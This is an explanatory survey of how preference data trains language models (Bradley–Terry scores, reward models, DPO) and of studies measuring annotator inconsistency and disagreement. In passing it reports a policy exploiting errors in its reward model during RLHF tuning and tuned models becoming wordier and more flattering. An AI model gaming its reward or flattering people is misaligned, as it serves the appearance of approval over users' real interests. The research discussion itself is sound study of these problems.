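# Do Language Models Learn the Preferences in Human Feedback Data? How the Gap Is Measured

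## What preference data records and where a gap can open

A language model trained only on text learns to produce likely continuations of a prompt, whether or not they are good answers. Developers therefore train the model further on human judgements. They show a person, called an annotator, two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. Each record is called a preference pair, and the larger public collections hold several hundred thousand.

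Developers use the pairs in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They then tune the language model, called the policy in this role, to write answers that score highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they tune the policy on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to revealed preference theory in economics, the idea that an observer can learn an actor's goals from their behaviour. But a tuned model can write answers that people like without having learned the ordering of answers that produced the labels.

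### From a choice to a score

HH-RLHF is one of the most widely used preference datasets. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) built it for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by hiring crowdworkers to chat with language models. At each turn, the worker saw two candidate answers and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful answer. Workers could mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so the data doesn't distinguish mild preferences from strong ones. They also largely let workers decide what "helpful" meant.

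To turn such choices into scores, most researchers use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a score *r*, and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Suppose three in four annotators prefer answer A to answer B. Those 3 to 1 odds correspond to a score difference of ln 3, about 1.10. An even split corresponds to a difference of zero, and a nine-in-ten majority to ln 9, about 2.20.

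Because score differences add up, if A beats B three times in four and B beats C three times in four, the model predicts that A leads C by 2.20 and beats it nine times in ten. People's actual choices may differ. They may even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to people judging different comparisons on different qualities of an answer. The formula also gives A the same 1.10 lead over B whether one annotator in four firmly prefers B or every annotator wavers and picks B a quarter of the time.

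In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) examine what happens when choices break the Bradley–Terry assumption. They prove that fitting the model finds the scores whose predictions come closest to how often one answer beats another in the dataset, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. Training can recover the true frequencies if they fit the Bradley–Terry formula, but otherwise extra data stops helping beyond a certain point. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points where the formula held and 6.6 points where the researchers had deliberately broken it, although the learned scores approached the same target in both cases.

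Pukdee and colleagues also say the formula is safe when, for each prompt, the process that produces the preferred answers is independent of the one that produces the rejected answers. A dataset whose preferred answers are edited versions of the rejected ones badly violates this condition.

### From scores to a tuned model

A reward model is usually a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it by minimizing

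$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where *y<sub>w</sub>* is the preferred answer, *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one, and the average runs over all pairs in the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. If a pair carries many labels that split 3 to 1, the loss is lowest when the difference equals ln 3, as it should be.

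Most pairs have only one label, though. For these pairs, the loss keeps falling as the difference between the two scores grows, just as it would if everyone had agreed. The estimate is limited only when similar comparisons elsewhere in the data went the other way, because the network cannot fit both them and this pair with a huge difference. A reward model's estimate that 75% of people would prefer an answer is therefore usually an inference from other people's choices about other answers.

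The next step in RLHF is to tune the policy, written π, to earn high reward without moving too far from the reference model, the policy as it was before preference tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

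The second term is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The coefficient β sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(*r*/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

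$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*) cheaply, since it sums over all possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between answers to the same prompt, so the *Z*(*x*) term cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

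$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The implicit reward, β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>), measures how much more likely an answer is under the tuned model than under the reference model.

A policy can therefore recover the annotators' preference perfectly in its implicit reward and still be more likely to write the answer they rejected. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer 20 times the probability of the preferred one in the pair that annotators split 3 to 1. Perfect training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by 3 raised to the power 1/β. With β at 1 the factor is 3, and the rejected answer remains almost seven times as likely. With β at 0.5 the factor is 9, and the rejected answer is still more than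 twice as likely. The preferred answer becomes more likely only at a low β such as 0.1, where the factor is 59,049. The difference in implicit reward is exactly ln 3 in all three cases. Reward accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward, can thus differ from ranking accuracy, the share in which it gets the higher probability.

### What the labels leave open

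Some properties of a score cannot be determined from any number of comparisons. For example, adding 50 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the differences between those scores unchanged, so every label remains as likely as before. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that two reward functions imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

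The ambiguity therefore does not harm tuning, but it can mislead anyone who compares scores across prompts. A score of 8 for an answer about tenancy law and 3 for an answer about bread does not mean that the first answer is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that researchers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and not treat its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

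Preference data is weaker evidence for the size of a score difference than for its sign. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) examined what would remain unknown even with infinite data. They found that noisy choices can reveal more than perfect ones. If an annotator always picks the better answer, the choices show only the order of the answers, because they are the same whether the gap is small or large. When an annotator errs more often on close pairs, the error rate also reveals the size of the gap.

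This works only if the errors follow the assumed pattern, and Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends heavily on it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that if the noise can differ between answers, the scale cannot be recovered, because multiplying all the scores and all the noise levels by the same number leaves the labels equally likely. The paper proposes collecting extra data on whether single answers meet a fixed threshold. Two such thresholds are enough to determine both the scores and the noise. Without them, the 1.10 in the running example depends partly on a conventional choice of scale.

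Pairwise labels also cannot show how many kinds of annotator there are or what each kind prefers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that learning this requires rankings of three or more answers.

A gap can also open where no comparison was made. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition for a fixed list of items: comparisons determine the scores, up to a constant, if they link all the items into one strongly connected graph. If annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the labels don't determine how a poem should score against a program. Language-model data is far sparser, since a typical answer appears in only a few pairs, all under one prompt. The pairs are linked only by the features that the neural network treats as shared. The guarantee that Pukdee and colleagues prove covers only pairs that the data collection could have produced, so the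 scores for other pairs depend on how the network generalizes.

Pukdee and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters in practice. They trained small reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose collection. The model trained on UltraFeedback ordered 82.2% of test pairs correctly, compared with 78.4% for the model trained on SHP, a set of Reddit comments, and 74.0% for the model trained on HH-RLHF. The HH-RLHF model separated answers by wider margins than the SHP model, but its training pairs were less well connected to the test pairs by the researchers' measure. The comparison is limited because the test labels came from another reward model and the four datasets differ in much besides connectivity. The results still fit the theory that a model can learn its own pairs with confidence and order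 unfamiliar ones less well.

### Where the ordering can get lost

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF by its three steps: collecting feedback, training the reward model and tuning the policy. A finer division into five links is more useful for asking whether a preference ordering is preserved through these steps.

A gap can first open between what a person prefers and the label they give. Annotators may answer differently on another day, or may miss something they would care about if they noticed it. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying is not helpful, yet the workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work.

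At the second link, developers merge many people's labels into one score. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found that current practice often assumes that preferences are stable, universal and objective. When annotators disagree, one score has to represent them all. It also has to cover many qualities. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the things a reward model combines into one number.

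The third link is from the labels to the reward model, which may fit the training pairs using a feature that only correlates with the preference. The fourth is from the reward model to the policy. The penalty for diverging from the reference model, incomplete training and new kinds of answers can each break this link. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and tuned a policy against one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in tuning gave higher scores, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that reward model.

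The last place a gap can open is between the policy's outputs and its internal activations. Two policies can assign the same probabilities to the same answers but compute those probabilities differently, and only tests of the activations can distinguish them.

A trained model's output seldom reveals whether an error came from the labels or from how the model learned from them. Bai and colleagues had a test item about how US presidential elections work. One answer admitted ignorance, while the other was fluent and detailed but claimed that there are 270 electors, when there are 538. Their reward models strongly favoured the fluent answer. The workers may have rewarded fluency, which would be a fault in the labels. The researchers suggest instead that the reward models may have generalized badly, because a human wrote the fluent answer and the training data contained only machine-written ones.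 The scores alone cannot settle which explanation is right. Outsiders have even less evidence about commercial models, and Lambert notes that they cannot check whether a trained model reflects the instructions its annotators received.

### Two ways to test for a gap

One strategy is to choose a preference, generate labels from it, train a model on those labels and check whether the model has recovered the preference. Pukdee and colleagues do this in simulations with 16 artificial items and a known score for every pairing.

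Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, did the same with full-sized language models. They had GPT-4o label pairs of answers by which one leaned further towards a chosen value, such as tradition over secular reason. They then trained Llama models on the labels using several methods, including DPO, and had the same GPT-4o judge compare the trained models with the originals. The judge matched hand labels only 78% to 86% of the time, but this hardly matters here because the models were meant to learn the judge's own preference.

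The fine-tuned models won only about half of the comparisons when the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling, even with candidates from 21 different models. Win rates rose to roughly 70–90% when a single model wrote four deliberately different answers at once, although the labelling rule was the same. Ordinary sampling had produced answers too similar on the value in question for any choice between them to reflect the preference.

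Planting a rule tests the training cleanly, but it skips the first link. GPT-4o doesn't tire as a human annotator does, and the rule it applies may be much simpler than what a person wants. The other strategy keeps real labels and compares the model's score with the best score those labels allow, which is often well below 100%. If annotators split 3 to 1 on every pair, a perfect predictor would match a randomly chosen annotator's label 75% of the time. Two randomly chosen annotators would agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), so agreement between people is not the ceiling. Bai and colleagues report about 63% agreement between their own researchers and the crowdworkers, which would be compatible with a considerably more accurate reward model. If the test labels are majority votes, the ceiling is 100%, because a perfect predictor of the majority would match every label.

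For a policy the limit depends on the reference model too. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive it from the solution of the RLHF objective. If a share α of annotators prefers *y<sub>w</sub>*, a perfectly trained policy ranks the pair correctly when

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} > 1$$

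The share of pairs that pass is the highest ranking accuracy achievable with the given labels and reference model. It is hard to calculate because it depends on α, the share of annotators who prefer the chosen response, and Chen and colleagues found that the vast majority of datasets either used one annotator per pair or published only the combined result. Setting α to 1 based on a single annotator's choice treats every pair as unanimous, so the highest achievable accuracy is wrongly calculated as 100%.

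Researchers can partly work around having only one label per pair by checking a reward model's calibration. They pool all the pairs to which the model gives a score difference near 1.10 and check whether annotators chose the higher-scored answer in about three quarters of them. Bai and colleagues' reward models were well calibrated when trained on helpfulness data alone and slightly underconfident when trained on the helpful and harmless data together. But a calibrated model can still be a poor one. A model that gave every pair a difference of zero would be right half the time, as it predicted, without distinguishing better answers from worse ones.

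### The datasets

Which test is possible depends on the dataset, and six names recur in this research.

| Dataset | Who gave the preferences | Labels per pair | Answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | US crowdworkers | One | Two model answers at each turn of a conversation |
| SHP | Reddit users, by voting | One, inferred from vote totals | Two comments written by people |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | One, derived from its scores | Four answers per prompt, from a pool of 17 models |
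| PRISM | 1,500 annotators | One | Answers from 21 models in the opening turn |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 annotators in five countries | At least ten on 2,582 prompts | Four model answers, most of them written to differ |
| HelpSteer | Human annotators | Varies between releases | Model answers |

Two of these contain no individual human choices. UltraFeedback (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) consists of GPT-4's scores for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. High accuracy on it shows that a model has recovered GPT-4's ordering, which may differ from people's. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on these scores alone matched the human label in 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four human datasets.

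SHP's 385,000 preferences are inferred from votes. A comment counts as preferred over another if it was posted later and still has more votes, since earlier comments have had longer to collect them. According to Stanford's description of the dataset, voters can see the running total and tend to follow it, so the label may differ from what the same people would have chosen independently.

After their planted-preference experiment, Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Its annotators pick one answer out of four, so researchers who want pairs have to derive them from each choice. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of flattery in preference data, turned 3,144 such choices into 9,432 pairs by setting the chosen answer against each of the other three. The three pairs from each choice reflect a single decision and don't show how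 the annotator would have ranked the rejected answers. The prompts with ten or more annotators are more valuable for measuring a gap because they allow a direct estimate of α. Lambert cites Nvidia's HelpSteer as a rare example of open human preference data released with an account of how it was collected.

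## How stable one person's preferences are

When annotators split 3 to 1, they may have firm but different preferences, or they may each be wavering between the answers. Asking the same people again would distinguish these cases. Annotators with firm preferences would all repeat their choice, while annotators who each have a 75% chance of picking the more popular answer would repeat their choice only 62.5% of the time. Few preference datasets contain repeated questions, so it is usually impossible to tell from a label how firm the annotator's preference was, or whether they had one.

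In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should settle that last question before they work on combining labels. RLHF assumes that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining labels recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. Researchers have debated the third assumption for years. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt the first two, mainly for questions about values. They accept that people usually have a stable preference when one answer is clearly better.

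### Four kinds of response

Their argument draws on sixty years of survey research and psychology. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly, which suggested that many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it. They may choose one gamble over another and then put a higher value on the one they turned down. They also choose differently when a doctor describes a 90% survival rate as a 10% death rate.

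Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four kinds. Their examples come from PRISM, where participants scored model answers by moving a slider.

| Kind of response | Where the label comes from | Scores one person gave the same answer | Cases out of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting in reply to "Hello" | 25 |
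| Constructed preference | A judgement built on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, or careless reading | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may still be unsettled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | 1 |

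They recommend that developers drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and fix the task where it produces artifacts. Only genuine preferences are fully suitable for training. Label noise usually means that a label differs from the preference the annotator holds, so it doesn't cover non-attitudes, where the annotator has no preference.

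To sort responses, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency. They cover the same item at different times, the same request in different words, the same pair in the opposite order, and different items that concern the same value. For an annotator *a* who sees a set of repeated pairs *X*<sub>rep</sub> at times *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub>, consistency over time is the share of choices *r* that stay the same:

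$$\mathrm{Temp}_a = \frac{1}{|X_{\mathrm{rep}}|}\sum_{x\in X_{\mathrm{rep}}}\mathbf{1}\big[r_a(x,t_1)=r_a(x,t_2)\big]$$

Someone who guesses between two answers will score about 0.5. Someone who reads both carefully and finds them equally good will also score about 0.5, unless the task allows ties. Ghafouri and colleagues count scores within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale as consistent.

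The paper treats instability over time as a sign of non-attitudes and sensitivity to wording as a sign of constructed preferences. But a person who guesses will fail both tests, and the two kinds overlap heavily, according to the paper. In practice, the researcher separates them by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. The tests also miss differences in how annotators understand the question. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can pass.

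### Repeated scores in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where one person had scored nearly identical material more than once. They found 683 such pairs, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. In a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, they counted 43,933 pairs and found 54.9% of them inconsistent. These figures are hard to reconcile. The larger pool probably includes many different answers to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently. They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, which fits the second result better than the first.

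Some of the 136 inconsistent pairs are doubtful cases, since only 65 had identical answers as well as identical prompts. In 44 of those 65, the same model wrote both answers. The table lists these 44 pairs, whose scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90.

The researchers coded each case by content type, answer quality, score pattern, number of competing criteria and the plausibility of a real preference, then classified it by weighing these features without a fixed rule. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They treat this as support for the taxonomy, but they had used content type to help classify the cases. They also examined only inconsistent repeats, so the 57% share of non-attitudes among them doesn't show how often annotators lack a preference overall.

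In some cases, participants may also have given both scores in the same turn, with no time between them. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, explain that after the opening turn of a conversation, participants scored two answers from the same model at every turn. If the model produced the same short reply twice, this would create an "identical repeat" within a single turn. Several of the 44 cases look like this. In one, the prompt thanks the model for its helpful advice and the reply mentions investing, an exchange that is unlikely to occur word for word in two conversations. A participant who scored those two replies 100 and 50 may have assumed that they must differ somehow. The label is still bad, but it is weak evidence about whether preferences last. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that the slider adds some noise to each person's scores.

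### Different wording in PluriHarms

To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used another dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The dataset has no model answers to compare. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts, with 673 pairs of ratings. In 240 of these (35.7%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points.

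That count overstates the problem because Ghafouri and colleagues judged only three of the seven prompt pairs to be equivalent. In the other four, they expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. Their fuller breakdown implies that in 106 of the 240 cases the annotator rated the prompts in the expected order, with a gap of more than 15 points. A better measure is the 78 cases (11.6%) they call strongly inconsistent. In 47 of these, ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points, and in the other 31 the annotator rated the prompt expected to be milder as clearly more harmful.

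The three equivalent pairs gave very different results:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One annotator rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0, but the prompts may not have been equivalent. For their prompts, Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and the final set could include two versions of the same request. Some pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues treat as rewordings may therefore have been meant to differ in harm. One researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues say independent validation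 would strengthen those judgements.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency changes a group's average rating. For each annotator, they divided the variance of ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance among random sets of that person's ratings, and called the result the inconsistency ratio. The half of the annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing either half would move the overall average by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points, though the abstract describes the full 13.2 points as the shift that filtering causes.

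The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority judgement on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. According to the appendix, the majority judgement changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew panels only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Only the two counts combined come close to 18.6%. PluriHarms also contains an unusually large share of borderline prompts, where small changes flip a majority most easily.

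A deeper problem is that the inconsistency ratio can be high for an annotator who carefully distinguishes mild from severe requests on one theme, because Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful the prompts were. An annotator who rates everything about self-harm at 95 gets a low ratio. The finding that "consistent" annotators are stricter may partly reflect this difference in rating style.

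### Repeating a real choice

None of these tests repeats the task that most preference datasets use, a choice between two answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated it on a small scale. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on personal information about them and the other did not. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

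They favoured the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons the difference could be chance. Switching to "about the same" would also count as a failure to repeat, so complete reversals may be rarer than these figures suggest.

People's inconsistency also limits how well any reward model can predict the labels. If every pair were equally uncertain and there were no ties, a repeat rate of 68% would mean that people pick their favoured answer 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), so a perfect predictor would match 80% of the labels. If 36% of the preferences were completely firm and the rest were coin flips, the repeat rate would be the same, but a perfect predictor would match only 68% of the labels.

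The researchers then used only the "much better" pairs, a stricter version of Bai and colleagues' decision to drop their weakest preferences. The researchers' reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of these choices for people who were not in its training data. By the same calculation as before, the 73.9% repeat rate implies that the highest possible accuracy is between 74% and 85%, so the model was closer to the best possible result than its accuracy suggests.

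People can be more consistent when the question is better defined. How similar two answers are, for example, is easier to define than which one someone would rather receive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of answers, and their ratings remained highly stable when they saw the same pairs again in reversed order after a long delay.

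*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence over a longer period. It brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years to try new models. The researchers had tuned one model on everyone's old ratings and tuned another to adapt to each person as well. Participants preferred both to the off-the-shelf model, so the old labels still contained information about what people like. Both models had also become wordier and more flattering, so they may have picked up tastes that most people share. Adapting to the individual added little, perhaps because personal preferences had changed in two years or because PRISM's roughly 46 ratings per person were too few to learn them from.

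### Scores and choices can disagree

The way annotators report a preference can change which answer they seem to prefer. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Some annotators scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, while others chose between the two or called them equal. The preference implied by the scores differed from the direct choice in 59.4% of pairs.

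In most of these conflicts, one method produced a tie and the other a preference. The two methods produced opposite preferences in only 14.2% of pairs, and when neither produced a tie, they agreed about two times in three. Thirteen people scored the answers and thirteen others chose between them, so the result doesn't show that individuals contradicted themselves. Isolating the effect of the method would also require knowing how often two separate groups agree when both use the same method.

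Annotators' explanations suggest that the way feedback is collected affects their judgments. In one case, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while annotators who scored each answer separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

How people gave their judgments also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by choosing between answers, the win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the score-trained reward model and to 45.1% with the choice-trained one. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 5.0 points with the score-trained model and 4.3 with the choice-trained one. A developer could conclude from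 the first test that training on choices is clearly better, or from the second that it makes no difference.

### Errors that repeat

Repeating a question can't expose a mistake that the annotator makes every time. For example, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, found that crowdworkers judging models of that period missed many factual errors, and missed more of them when the answer sounded confident. The researchers instructed models to answer either cautiously or with authority, asked the workers to mark errors, and then checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves.

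Confident answers also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This correlation alone is weak evidence, since good answers may sound more confident. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence, although they acknowledge that their annotations aren't an unbiased standard.

A person's general impression of an answer can also affect how they judge its specific qualities. As a check, Hosking and colleagues included answers written for a different prompt. Workers marked these as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request.

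An annotator with this habit might prefer the same confident, false answer every time. The label would accurately record their preference at the time, but they might well choose differently if someone pointed out the error. Highly consistent labels can therefore still favor false answers.

### Would better models or more labels help?

One objection Ghafouri and colleagues discuss is that reward modelling already has the tools it needs, because a model can estimate a separate noise level for each annotator or item. They reply that the four kinds of response need different treatment, which extra noise parameters don't provide.

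This reply is less convincing when annotators are purely guessing. If they have no preference between two greetings and choose at random, their labels will split evenly and the Bradley–Terry model will correctly give the greetings equal scores. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is worth training on. Labels that depend on something irrelevant, such as which answer came first, are a harder problem. A model could correct for that only if the developers had varied the order and recorded it. Richer noise models therefore need much the same repeated and varied questions as the consistency tests.

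Another objection is that the annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but they give no figures. Inattention could explain many of their cases, since people probably take the least care over trivial exchanges like "Hello". But it can't explain everything, because workers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed errors in confident text even though most were clearly reading. They scored the misplaced answers lower more than 97% of the time.

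The most important practical objection is that inconsistencies average out in large datasets. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, offers some support. When the researchers repeatedly split their human judgements into random halves, the overall preferences in the two halves matched closely, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975. But both halves were collected through the same interface from annotators with the same habits, so a bias common to most annotators would appear in both.

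PluriHarms contains examples of each outcome. Many people gave the two security-research prompts very different ratings, but the averages were only 1.1 points apart. With the reactor prompts, a gap of 14.9 points remained after averaging over about 90 people. If the reactor prompts were equivalent, adding more annotators of the same kind would only have measured the effect of the wording more precisely.

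### When annotators share a bad day

Working conditions could also shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who spend long periods on distressing material may start to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If so, the same person would give different labels under different conditions.

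A large dataset wouldn't remove the effect of strain on annotators. If a share *f* of the labels comes from annotators under strain, and strain changes the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the average preference moves by *f*δ however many labels there are. For example, if strain affects 20% of labels and raises that chance by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted score difference is about 0.12 instead of zero. Even this small difference would have a large effect on the model. With the coefficient β at 0.1, ideal RLHF tuning would multiply the favoured answer's probability relative to the other's by about 3.3.

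These numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no annotator data or results from their proposed pilot study. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, and they say little is known about people who compare model answers. The most direct test would check whether an annotator's preference for emotional support grows with exposure to distressing content, but only companies hold the work records needed for this.

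The pilot wouldn't settle the matter either. It would compare the emotional style of three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the training stage the pilot focuses on, so any change in style at that stage could have come from GPT-4o's judgements. The researchers accept that their design can't link a model's style to the state of human annotators.

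### What repeated questions would cost

Checking for instability is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the first showing and the repeat. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to estimate the stability of a whole dataset but not to judge individuals. An annotator who makes the same choice 80% of the time in the long run could easily score from 65% to 95% on 20 repeats.

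That makes it risky to exclude people based on such a test. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so developers can't use these traits to screen people in advance. Filtering can also change the results. In PluriHarms, keeping only the annotators with low inconsistency ratios would have favoured the people who judged prompts most harshly. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators, or giving their labels less weight, improves a reward model.

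## What one score recovers when annotators disagree

Even annotators with stable preferences would give conflicting labels if they wanted different things from an answer. A reward model gives each answer only one score, so its training has to resolve the conflict somehow.

Researchers could hardly study disagreement between annotators while public datasets contained only one label per pair or the majority's choice. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) worked with the creators of two datasets to release every annotator's judgement. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between a person's scores for the two answers as that person's preference. They counted a pair as contested if annotators favoured different answers and at least one of them had more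 than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

### Why annotators disagree

The researchers read samples of contested pairs and sorted the reasons for the disagreement into ten categories. The shares add up to more than 100% because a pair can be contested for several reasons.

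| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
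| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken answers | 14% | 24% |

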